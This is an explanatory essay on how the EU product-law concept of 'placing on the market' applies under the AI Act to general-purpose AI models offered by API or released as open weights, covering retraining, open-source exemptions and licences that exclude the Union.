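# "Placing on the market" in EU law and its application to AI models offered by API or as open weights

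## What "placing on the market" means for goods, and how the AI Act adopted it

In European Union product law, "placing on the market" means the first time a business supplies a particular product for distribution or use in the Union. The EU ties most of its product rules to that moment. A toy maker has to finish its safety assessment and affix the CE mark (the maker's declaration that the toy meets EU requirements) before placing a toy on the market, and inspectors judge the toy by the rules that applied on that day. In 2024 the EU carried the term over into its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). Under the Act, the developer of a general-purpose AI model comes under legal duties when it places the model on the market. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their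 own products.

Many developers keep these models on their own servers and let customers send requests through an API, a programming interface reached over the internet. Some publish a model's trained parameters, its "weights", for anyone to download. Others keep a model for their own staff or a few chosen partners. Whether each of these counts as placing on the market, and on what date, depends on a test that officials wrote with manufactured goods in mind.

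### Why product law fixes one moment

The New Legislative Framework (NLF) is the set of common rules that the EU adopted in 2008 for its product legislation. It includes Decision 768/2008, which contains standard definitions and clauses that legislators copy into individual laws on products such as machinery, toys, lifts and radio equipment. Making a product available on the market means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Placing it on the market means making it available for the first time. The European Commission explains the definitions in more detail in the Blue Guide, a manual on product rules that it last revised in 2022.

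The law may change while a product is on its way from factory to user. Because the applicable rules are fixed when the product is placed on the market, everyone in the supply chain knows which version governs it. A shop that bought compliant heaters last year can go on selling them after the requirements tighten, unless the new law provides otherwise. Responsibilities also depend on who places the product on the market. Only a manufacturer or an importer can do so, and by then the manufacturer must have completed the risk assessment, the conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that the product meets the requirements), the technical file and the marking. Anyone who then resells the product is only "making it available", and has lighter duties of checking and traceability.

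The Blue Guide is not legally binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the definitions. In Noerr's *EU's new Blue Guide*, lawyers object that the Commission sometimes stretches legal definitions beyond their wording and presents the result as interpretation. The same complaint applies to AI, where the Commission has again used non-binding guidelines, issued in July 2025, to explain when a developer places a model on the market.

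### The Blue Guide's test, step by step

A product can be placed on the market only once it is finished. A signed contract for a machine that the manufacturer has not yet built does not place the machine on the market, even if the customer has already paid.

There must then be an offer or agreement, written or spoken, between at least two persons to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the product. This is usually a sale, but a loan, hire, lease or gift also counts. The recipient need not pay, and the supplier need not physically hand over the product, so a machine can be placed on the market while it is still in the manufacturer's yard. In a footnote, the Commission excludes intellectual property rights from these "other rights". The exclusion doesn't matter for a drill, but it is awkward for software, because customers normally receive software under a copyright licence,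 which would be the most obvious right to cite.

The supply must also be part of a commercial activity, which the Commission understands as providing goods in a business-related context. A non-profit organisation can meet this condition. The Commission considers how regular the supplies are, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. It would normally exclude a hobbyist or charity that occasionally gives something away.

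Finally, the supply must be aimed at the Union market. An online seller meets this condition if it targets users in the Union, judged by where it delivers, which languages it uses and how customers can pay. It is not enough that people in the Union can open its website.

Under the general test, an offer can be enough to place a product on the market. But when someone in the EU buys directly from a seller outside it, the Commission dates the placing from the confirmed order for a specific, finished item that is ready to ship. It also treats the item as "made available" from the earlier offer, so that inspectors can step in. Taken literally, the two dates conflict, because placing on the market is the first making available. The earlier date seems best read as a legal fiction for inspection purposes. The Commission also lists goods that do not count as placed on the market, including goods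 in transit, goods made for export, most goods made for the maker's own use, and pre-production units sent out for testing.

All of this applies to each individual item rather than to a product type. A manufacturer of saws places each saw on the market once, for the whole Union. Suppose a manufacturer plans to make 1,000 identical saws, and a stricter safety rule applies from 1 March.

| Saws | Situation on 1 March | Rule that applies |
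|---|---|---|
| 400 | A distributor bought them in January and still has half of them in its warehouse | Old |
| 100 | A furniture company bought them, finished, in February, but has not collected them | Old |
| 300 | Finished, in the manufacturer's own stock, not yet on offer to anyone | New |
| 200 | Customers ordered them in February; the factory has not built them | New |

So 500 saws may go into use under the old rule, while 500 others of the same design must meet the new one. Hiring out the same saw repeatedly does not place it on the market again, but rebuilding it might. The Commission treats an overhauled product as new if the overhaul changes its performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, if the hazard has changed or the risk has grown, and if someone then makes the product available again. It applies the same conditions to software updates.

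Counting by the item works for saws because they are countable and each has its own history. Copies of a computer program are identical, and the seller can produce another at almost no cost. The Commission has already met this problem under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft guidance on that act draws on the Blue Guide to explain placing on the market. *Placing software on the market*, a participant's post to an Eclipse Foundation mailing list on compliance, describes drafts that the Commission's expert group had received. Those drafts treat each purchase as a separate product that is placed on the market separately, even when the copies match bit for bit. But they treat all copies offered for download on a given platform as placed on the day the software first became available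 there.

The EU legislature took a similar approach to AI in July 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Recital 39 (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) concerns the grace period for high-risk AI systems already on the market when the new requirements begin to apply. If a provider lawfully supplied at least one unit before the cut-off date, later units of the same "type and model" also get the grace period as long as their design stays the same. Under that approach, all 1,000 saws would fall under the old rule. The recital covers only this grace period for high-risk systems, so it does not settle how to count a general-purpose model.

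### Putting into service

Some product laws also apply on "putting into service", which is the first use of a product in the Union for its intended purpose. This helps cover products that reach their user without an ordinary sale of a finished article, such as a lift, which the installer assembles inside the building. Some laws, including the one on machinery, also cover equipment that a manufacturer builds for its own use.

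The AI Act has both triggers. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, making available means supplying a system or a general-purpose model commercially, whether paid or free, for distribution or use in the Union. This is the NLF definition without the word "consumption". Placing on the market again means making a system or model available for the first time. A provider puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system directly to a deployer for first use, or starts using it itself in the Union, in either case for the system's intended purpose. (A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than privately.) A company that builds a tool for screening job applications and uses it only in its own personnel department has therefore put a system into service without offering it to anyone else.

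The definition of putting into service does not mention models, so a developer can place a *system* on the market or put it into service, but can only place a *model* on the market. Recital 97 describes models as essential components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. The definition may omit models because putting into service depends on an intended purpose, meaning the specific use the provider had in mind, and a general-purpose model by its nature does not have one.

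### How models entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered AI systems and did not mention general-purpose models. It defined making available, placing on the market and putting into service only for systems, and it imposed the heaviest duties on systems with a high-risk use, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

The rules on general-purpose AI were added in stages. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position in December 2022 and added a title on "general purpose AI systems", which it defined regardless of how a provider placed them on the market or put them into service. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, with separate duties for providers of "foundation models". Under Parliament's Article 28b, a provider had to meet those duties before making the model available on the market *or putting it into service*,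 whether the model was supplied alone, inside a product, under an open-source licence or as a service. (A recital was more lenient about components shared in open repositories.) In December 2023 the negotiators settled on the present category, the general-purpose AI model, and gave it its own chapter. They extended the definitions of "making available" and "placing on the market" to models, but not the definition of "putting into service". Because Parliament had proposed a broader trigger for models, the narrower one is hard to attribute to oversight alone.

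Article 2(1)(a) of the final text applies the Act to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, and to those that place general-purpose models on the market there, wherever the provider is based. Article 3(3) defines a provider as whoever develops a system or model, or commissions one, and then, under its own name, places it on the market or (for a system only) puts it into service. Read literally, this definition excludes a company that trains a model but never places it on the market. Recital 97 narrows this exclusion by treating a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and then makes that system available or puts it into service.

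Several concepts that accompany placing on the market for goods have no equivalent for AI models. The AI Act's definitions of importer, distributor, recall, withdrawal and substantial modification, as the European Commission reproduces them, cover only AI systems. The Act therefore provides for no importer to place a foreign model on the market instead of its developer, and it does not define when a changed model becomes a new one.

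Other passages still refer only to AI systems, not models. Recital 1, in the text from the Council of the European Union (2024), describes the Act as a framework for developing, placing on the market, putting into service and using AI systems. The exclusion for military and national security purposes, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), likewise covers only systems. Article 2(6) makes the opposite mistake by exempting AI models "put into service" solely for scientific research, although a model cannot be put into service under the Act's definitions.

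Recital 9 is more directly relevant to the Blue Guide's authority. Under that recital, rules on high-risk AI systems should be consistent with Regulation 765/2008, one of the founding acts of the NLF (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). This is a good reason to read the definitions as product lawyers do for high-risk systems. The case for doing so is weaker for general-purpose models, where it depends on the shared wording and the presumption that a term keeps one meaning throughout a law.

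### What follows for a model's provider

Once the Act applies, Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation on the model, including its training and testing, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The provider must also give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing its model on the market.

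Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks it poses at Union level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

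These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its power to fine model providers a year later. For models placed on the market before August 2025, Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply. That deadline makes most sense if a model has a single date of placing. If every download were a separate unit, as every saw is, the later deadline would cover only the pre-August 2025 downloads of a set of weights released in 2024.

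### Revision of the rules

The Digital Omnibus left the AI Act's definitions of "placing on the market", "making available on the market" and "putting into service" (Article 3, points 9 to 11) as adopted in 2024. It amended Article 3 only by clarifying "safety component" and adding definitions for two categories of smaller company.

The Commission is revising the NLF itself but is behind schedule. In June, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that the reviews of the NLF, the Market Surveillance Regulation and the Standardisation Regulation had been combined under the name "European product act". A paper from the Council of the European Union (2026) describes the package as a Product Act that merges the revised NLF with market surveillance, plus a separate regulation on standards. In its reply to a resolution of Parliament, the Commission said it was aiming for the third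 quarter of 2026 (European Parliament, 2026).

Only the standards part has appeared. The Commission had proposed it by 7 October, when EUbusiness published *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The Product Act was due the same month but had not appeared by 25 November, and Soares (2026) described it as delayed in *Black Friday Comes With a Price as EU Tightens Scrutiny*. Members of Parliament and consumer groups mainly want it to make online marketplaces responsible for unsafe goods. The draft import law covered in Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) dealt with the same issues, namely marketplace liability, a surveillance fee and central enforcement.

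It is therefore unclear whether the Commission will also propose a new definition of placing on the market. A new NLF definition would not automatically apply to AI models, because the AI Act has its own definitions, which the legislature would have to amend. A rewritten Blue Guide could have an effect sooner, since the Commission can change its interpretation of the existing definition without the approval of Parliament or the Council.

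## Models served through an API

Suppose a software company in Milan pays for access to a language model hosted in Oregon. Its program sends text over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and send back an answer. Thousands of other customers use the same servers at the same time. The weights stay on those servers, and the Milan company can't copy them. It receives no unit of the model and has nothing to return when the contract ends.

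### The channels in recital 97 and the guidelines

Recital 97 of the AI Act gives libraries, APIs, direct download and physical copies as examples of ways a developer may place a general-purpose model on the market. Paragraph 53 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds cloud computing services, copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, chatbots on a website, apps from an app store and an example of internal use. A model is placed on the market only when it is first made available in the Union, so a developer that opens its API to European customers in March and launches a chatbot on the same model in September has placed the model on the market once, in March.

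The chatbot and the app are AI systems rather than bare models because the developer has added an interface to the model. They bring the model within the Act through recital 97's rule on models that a provider builds into its own systems. Bird & Bird calls this rule a "legal fiction" in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* and regrets that the Commission quotes it without explaining its limits.

API access can also bring a model to the Union indirectly. For example, a developer in the United States might sell access only to an American start-up, which builds an app on the model and launches it in Spain. In the European Commission's view, launching the app also places the model on the Union market, and the developer is the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding use in the Union, in which case the start-up becomes the model's provider. The Commission's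 stated reason is that all general-purpose models used in the Union should comply. The definition of "placing on the market" supports the Commission's view only loosely, since the developer has dealt with nobody in the Union. The exception is harsh on the start-up, which would have to document the training of a model it can only query.

Under the Blue Guide, the test for direct sales is whether the seller targets the Union. A slide presentation by DG GROW (2024), the Commission department responsible for product rules, contrasts two editions of the guide. Under the 2016 edition, the seller needed a website or catalogue that targeted the Union and included "an ordering and shipping system". The 2022 edition relies on a legal presumption that products offered online are available on the Union market if the offer targets end users there. The 2022 version suits an API better because nothing is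 shipped. But the presumption concerns products offered for sale, so it can help show that a supply takes place in the Union, but not that giving access to a model is a supply.

### Whether access counts as supply

Paragraph 54 of the guidelines says to interpret the list of channels case by case, in line with the Blue Guide and the Act's own provisions. The Blue Guide is hard to apply to API access. The customer gets neither ownership nor possession of the model, so access would have to transfer some "other right" in it. The contract gives the customer a right to send requests and receive answers, but it is doubtful that this is a right *in the model*. A company that hires a saw gets possession of it, whereas an API customer is more like a carpenter who sends timber to a workshop to be cut. The workshop owner does not place the saw on the market by cutting the timber.

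A copyright licence does not count as one of these "other rights", because the Blue Guide excludes intellectual property from them. A machine can be placed on the market while it is still in the supplier's yard, but its buyer is entitled to that particular machine, whereas an API customer is not entitled to any copy of the weights. EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation* (2026), a guide for the nonwovens industry, reprints the passage showing that the test also requires manufacture to be finished. An API provider may keep training the model while customers use it. API access therefore probably fails a strict application of the goods test.

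Recital 97 alone cannot fix that, because the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU act has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions. A recital can still help a court choose between readings that the words of an article allow. Much therefore depends on Article 3(10), which defines making a model available as the commercial "supply" of it "for distribution or use" in the Union.

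The article does not require a transfer of rights. That condition comes from the Blue Guide, which does not bind the Court. The Act does not define "supply". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) infers that it means "making available", citing other EU product laws that define making available as a supply. That reasoning is circular and leaves open whether remote access is enough. The ordinary usage of "supply" is more helpful, which includes supplying electricity and broadband. EU tax law also distinguishes the supply of goods from the supply of services, so the word does not imply handing over an object. The supply can be for either "distribution" or "use", and an API customer seems to use the model, though it does not distribute it.

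An opponent could reply that the article requires the supply *of a model*, and that an API customer receives only outputs, just as a translation agency's client receives translations and not a translator. The comparison has some force, but it is limited because the agency decides how to do the work, whereas the API customer writes the instructions, adjusts the settings and builds its own product around the model's behaviour.

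Other articles support the wider reading. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", which presupposes several ways, although a download and a disc would satisfy that. Article 55 is better evidence because it requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to protect the model's physical infrastructure against attack, which makes most sense if the provider still runs the model. Article 53(2) relieves open-source providers of some duties when their weights are public, so the full set must be meant largely for providers that do not publish their weights. Many of those providers sell access through APIs and chatbots. If providing access did not count as supply, the Act would not cover the companies that its heaviest duties fit best.

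Read in context, Article 3(10) can therefore cover models offered through an API, and recital 97 removes most of the remaining doubt. Pistillo's reservations about stretching "placing on the market" beyond its natural meaning concern models with no outside customers, and they have less force where a developer sells access to outsiders. The weak point is paragraph 54, which presents this conclusion as an application of the Blue Guide, although a court would reach it more easily from the Act itself.

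### The objection that AI is a continuing service

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) criticised the product approach before the Act had any rules on general-purpose models. It used the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which was then available as an API to a "raw" model. The Commission's draft required providers of systems that interact with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with a machine. This rule assumed that a vendor assembles a chatbot and sells it to a user. It is harder to apply when someone uses GPT-3 to write Twitter posts. If OpenAI is the provider, it might have to end every output with "#bot", whatever the customer wants the text for. If the customer is the provider, a person who has typed a short prompt takes on the duties of a manufacturer.

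Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius proposed dropping the distinction between provider and user, and warned that API customers might have to carry out conformity assessments without the expertise to do so. They objected to how roles were assigned, and did not argue that AI is a service and therefore outside product law.

Edwards (2022) comes closer to that argument in *Expert opinion*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain. She wrote that AI is "not a product nor a 'one-off' service" but a system that many parties deliver dynamically. The manufacturer of a dishwasher knows best how to make it safe, so the law can sensibly put most duties on the manufacturer at the start. With AI, what later users do may matter as much as how the developer built it.

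In one of her examples, an academic publishes a training algorithm, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company builds the model into its software, and a government department buys access to run a public service. The system becomes high-risk only at that last step, and the department may have no access to the training data and neither the skill nor the legal right to change the model.

Later work has extended the point to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with other software. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) examine agents whose behaviour drifts in operation, which makes it hard to distinguish the adaptation a provider expected from a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also argue that the agent's actions in use do more to determine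 which other EU laws apply than its classification when it is placed on the market.

The usual reply is that the duties begin when a model is placed on the market and continue afterwards. According to the European Commission, a provider must keep a model's documentation up to date and apply its copyright policy throughout the model's life. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough reviews at intervals and before key decisions. Offering the model as a service through an API helps here, because the provider still controls the weights and can correct or withdraw the model for every customer at once. Product law was already moving in this direction. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that it has acquired controls after sale modelled on the monitoring of medicines, and that authorities can order online API providers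 to stop offering a product.

This reply is stronger on timing than on Edwards's point about many hands. The final Act entitles companies that build on a model to information about it, which answers part of her complaint about the drafts, but it gives them no power to make the developer change anything. If the model has no systemic risk, the provider's continuing duties mostly concern documents, and Article 53 does not require the provider to reassess the risks when an update changes the model's behaviour.

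### One model from pre-training onwards

If a provider's duties continue while it changes a model, there must be a way to tell whether the changed model is still the same one. For ordinary software, reuschlaw's *The 2022 Blue Guide goes online* explains that the Blue Guide likens updates to maintenance unless they amount to a substantial modification. Paragraph 23 of the guidelines takes a much broader approach for models. A model's life begins with the start of the "large pre-training run", the main training run on a large amount of data, which builds the model's general capabilities. Any further development by the provider or on its behalf is treated as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after the model is placed on the market.

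The European Commission's practical reason is that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, because developers merge the weights of several models, train one model on another's outputs (distillation) or store weights at lower precision (quantisation).

A model served through an API has no individual units to count, and its versions don't count as separate models, so each pre-training run yields one model with one date of placing on the market. Commercial names don't affect the count. A provider may sell several versions of a single model under different names. If it puts a newly pre-trained model behind an unchanged service name, it has placed two models on the market, even though the customer sees one service.

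The date of placing matters most for the 2027 deadline in Article 111(3), which applies only to models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. Paragraph 109 extends this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". Two invented models from the same provider, Aster and Birch, illustrate the effect. Each took 3 × 10^25 operations to train from scratch, so the Act presumes that both have systemic risk.

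| | Aster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Large pre-training run | 2024 | October 2025 |
| First offered by API in the Union | 10 July 2025 | April 2026 |
| Later development | Retrained in March 2026, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations | None |
| Provider must comply | By 2 August 2027 | From first placing, with notification earlier |

Although a customer comparing the two models in April 2026 might find little difference between them, the Commission can fine the provider for missing documentation on Birch from August 2026, while the provider has another year to produce Aster's. The provider also has to notify the Commission about Birch within two weeks of learning that its training will pass 10^25 operations. Since developers plan their computing in advance, this deadline could fall around October 2025, months before Birch has its first customer.

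The Commission's consultation paper of April 2025 had proposed a different rule. According to Bird & Bird, retraining by the original provider would have created a distinct model if it used more than a third of the original computation. Aster's retraining used half, so the retrained version would have been a new model in March 2026, with duties from the start. The final guidelines keep the one-third measure only for changes made by other companies.

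The wording of Article 111 gives the Commission some support. High-risk systems already on the market lose their special treatment under Article 111(2) if their design changes significantly, but Article 111(3) has no such condition for models. This doesn't establish that a heavily retrained model is still the model that the provider placed on the market in 2025. In paragraph 61, the Commission quotes the Blue Guide's view that important changes to a product's performance may make it a new product. It uses this view to decide when another company becomes a provider, but does not apply it to the original provider's own changes. Until August 2027, a provider therefore has a reason to rework an old model instead of pre-training a new one.

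In some cases, it is unclear whether a model is still Aster or a new model. If the provider resumes training Aster on a huge new body of data, paragraph 23 suggests that the result is still Aster. But the Commission defines the large pre-training run by its scale and purpose, and the new run might meet that definition itself. The guidelines also mention distillation without deciding whether a small model trained on Aster's outputs is a further stage of Aster or a model of its own.

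Further training can also bring a model under the stricter rules for systemic risk. A model released in June 2025 after 8 × 10^24 operations, and retrained in 2026 with another 4 × 10^24, reaches a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25. Providers must watch for this throughout a model's life. Read literally, Article 111(3) postpones the additional duties as well, since it covers all the obligations in the Act.

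### Software supplied online under other EU laws

The Cyber Resilience Act defines making available in almost the same words as the AI Act, as supply for distribution or use on the Union market. But it covers less online software, because the thing supplied must be a "product with digital elements". This is hardware or software together with any remote processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. If a phone app translates speech on its manufacturer's servers, the server side is part of the product. A service that customers reach only through a website or an API is generally outside the act, and recital 12 refers to the EU's separate cybersecurity directive for cloud services. The shared phrase "supply for use" therefore cannot settle by itself whether a law covers models served through an API,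 because much depends on what that law regards as the thing supplied.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products, takes the opposite approach. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Article 4 lists software as a product, and under recital 13 this holds whether the software is on a device or customers access it through the cloud or as a service. Here too, the legislature left the method of delivery to a recital, although the article covers software in general terms. Recital 14, which Pistillo quotes, treats software as commercially supplied if users provide money or, in most cases, personal data in exchange. A similar approach under the AI Act would make many free chatbots commercial. However, the directive's reasoning does not automatically apply to the AI Act, and the European Commission states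 that its AI guidelines do not apply to liability law.

The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 is the most awkward comparison for the Commission. It counts software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and Article 6(1) requires devices offered online to people in the Union to comply. Article 6(2) covers devices that nobody has placed on the market but that a company uses commercially to provide a diagnostic or therapeutic service to people in the Union. It would cover, for example, X-ray software that a firm outside the Union runs on its own computers, sending the results to a hospital in Lyon.

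The legislature evidently thought that a firm using its own software to produce diagnoses for a hospital might not be placing that software on the market, so it wrote a separate rule to cover such firms. The AI Act has no equivalent rule for models, which is a reasonable argument against treating API access as placing on the market. The best reply is that the hospital receives a finished diagnosis from someone else's use of the software, whereas an API customer operates the model itself, though remotely.

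All three laws also give more weight to later changes than paragraph 23 does. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 come under the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements if they are substantially modified after that date. Older medical devices lose their transitional period if the manufacturer significantly changes their design or intended purpose. Under the Product Liability Directive, a substantial modification restarts the ten-year period after which claims expire, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce. An old model retrained in 2027 could therefore count as a new product under that Directive while remaining the same model under the AI Act.

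## Models released as open weights

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed to leave most free sharing of AI outside the Act. Under recital 12b of its amendments (European Parliament, 2024), a developer would not place a free and open-source AI component on the market by uploading it to an open repository such as Hugging Face or GitHub. The developer's activity might still be commercial if it charged for the component or for technical support, earned money from other services through a software platform, or used personal data for anything beyond improving security, compatibility or interoperability.

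For the largest models, Parliament's articles contradicted its recital. Article 2(5e) denied the open-source exemption to "foundation models", and Article 28b applied to their providers even if the models were published under an open licence. Paul Keller's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (Open Future, 2023) concluded that developers who published a foundation model on a repository could not tell whether they had to comply. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* raised the same problem. EleutherAI's *Supporting OS in the AIAct*, from a group of companies and non-profits, asked lawmakers to confirm that publishing components in public repositories creates no duties.

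The negotiators did not give open-source developers that exemption for general-purpose models. The final Act keeps the sentence about repositories but changes its ending. In the European Commission's *Recital 103*, making components available through open repositories "should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation". The Act also keeps Parliament's list of commercial signs, in similar words, but uses it to determine who loses the open-source exceptions rather than who has placed something on the market. Parliament had also wanted to spare open-source developers the duties owed to companies that build on their work. The European Commission's *Recital 89* keeps that relief, but not for general-purpose models. The Act's broadest open-source exclusion, Article 2(12), which Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises, covers only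 AI systems.

After those changes, it is hard to argue that uploading a model for free never counts as placing it on the market. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market when it is first uploaded to a public repository for direct download in the Union.

### When a free release is commercial

The definition of "making available" covers free supply, but only "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's upload example doesn't mention this condition, but its general instruction to follow the Blue Guide implies it.

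Under the Blue Guide's test of a business-related context, a company that publishes weights to attract developers to its paid cloud service is acting commercially, even though nobody pays for the weights, while a student who uploads one model as a hobby is not. A university laboratory that releases a new model every few months with an industrial sponsor falls between the two. Private individuals have slightly less protection than they used to because, according to Cooley's *The New Blue EU Updates Key Blue Guide to Products Laws* (2022), the guide's 2022 edition dropped an earlier statement that sales between consumers are generally not commercial.

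The Cyber Resilience Act is more generous. Under its recital on free software (European Union, 2024), supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer doesn't monetise it, regardless of who financed its development. The Commission adopted guidance on the act in July 2026. According to the summary in Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a company does not place a free "community version" on the market even if it sells an almost identical paid edition. Offering optional paid support or a donation link doesn't change this. However, the software can count as placed on the market if the company uses it to monetise other products or services, or requires personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability.

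If the same rule applied to AI models, many companies that publish weights would have no duties under the AI Act. A guide on Hugging Face, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), suggests that the AI Act might take a similar approach, though it calls the limits of commercial activity a "somewhat open question".

Article 53(2) of the AI Act is evidence against applying the Cyber Resilience Act's rule, under which releasing unmonetised open-source software is not commercial, to AI models. The article exempts open-source providers from some duties but not others, and recital 103 limits the exemption to models that nobody monetises. If releasing an unmonetised model were never commercial, the developers who qualify for the exemption would have no duties to be exempted from. However, the monetisation condition appears only in the recital. On the article's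 wording alone, a monetised model with an open licence could qualify, so the exemption would still have some use under the Cyber Resilience Act's rule. Even so, the Blue Guide's test fits the AI Act better, because it excludes hobbyists without depriving Article 53(2) of its effect.

Universities may have another exemption, since the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Hugging Face guide applies this exclusion to models released mainly as scientific artefacts. That seems generous, because the Act requires research to be the sole purpose, and an open licence lets any business use the model for any purpose.

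### What the open-source exemption removes

Monetisation matters only for the exemption. A developer that acts commercially without monetising the model has the lighter set of duties. The table applies the two tests to four invented releases, none of which has systemic risk. Apache 2.0 is a widely used permissive licence.

| Release | Commercial activity? | Exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| A student uploads one model under Apache 2.0 | Probably not | Not needed |
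| A company publishes weights under Apache 2.0 and sells optional support | Yes | Yes |
| A company lets researchers use its weights free but charges businesses | Yes | No |
| A company gives its weights only to people who accept marketing use of their personal data | Yes | No |

Exempt providers don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model or, if they are outside the Union, appoint an authorised representative. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission explains that publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

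To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution or requires services with many users to sign a separate agreement. However, the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights.

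The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so their providers have the full set of duties, including preparing documentation and appointing a representative. The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights and accompanying information already provides much of the transparency the Act is meant to ensure. Neither reason makes a dangerous model safer, and if a model could help someone attack a power grid, an open licence only lets more people use it.

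Some of those duties are poorly suited to open weights. Protecting the model against theft has little point once anyone can download it. The developer also can't install a correction on other people's copies, so it has to do most of the useful work before releasing the weights.

### Who counts as the provider

If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider. The AI Office had already proposed this rule in April 2025, in the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. If a consortium commissions a model from several contributors, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Someone who copies the unchanged files to another site has no obvious role, because the Act defines distributors only for AI systems.

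#### Licences that exclude the Union

A developer outside the Union that releases open weights may, like an API developer, try to avoid being the provider by clearly excluding use in the Union. Whether this works depends heavily on the wording of the exclusion, as two well-known licences show.

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, released its language model Hunyuan-A13B in June 2025 under a licence that expressly excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids use of the model or its outputs there. It is unclear whether this keeps the model off the Union market, because the repository ordinarily serves the same file to users in the Union and elsewhere. The Commission wrote its exclusion rule for a developer that supplies a model to another company outside the Union, which is not quite the same as uploading it worldwide. Tencent could reply that under the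 Blue Guide a seller must target the Union for its product to count as being on the market there, and that its licence excludes the Union.

If the exclusion works, a company in Singapore that builds Hunyuan into an app and sells the app in Spain becomes the model's provider, even though it is breaching Tencent's licence.

Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, contain a narrower exclusion. They withhold the licence for multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people domiciled in the Union and companies with their principal place of business there, but not from end users of products that contain the models. The terms therefore allow an American company to build Llama 4 into an app and sell it to Spanish customers. Since the Commission requires the exclusion to cover systems intended for the Union market, Meta probably remains the provider.

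Meta can't rely on the open-source exemption either, because its licence requires services with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. A letter published by the Open Source Initiative (2025) objects that such models are free and open only until a business wants to compete with the developer. Excluding Europeans is also an obstacle to the exemption, because the Commission interprets "access" to mean that anyone interested can obtain the model, and it rejects unfair discrimination by country of origin. A developer that tries and fails to keep its model out of the Union is therefore likely to lose the exemption as well.

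#### Companies that modify the weights

Anyone who downloads open weights can train them further. The Commission treats a person who does so as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Engineers usually estimate training computation as six operations per parameter per token:

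6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

One third of the original training compute is 2 × 10^24 operations. A Danish company that trains the model on another 100 billion tokens of legal text uses 6 × 10^22 operations, or 1% of the original, and does not become a provider. It would have to train on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to exceed the one-third threshold.

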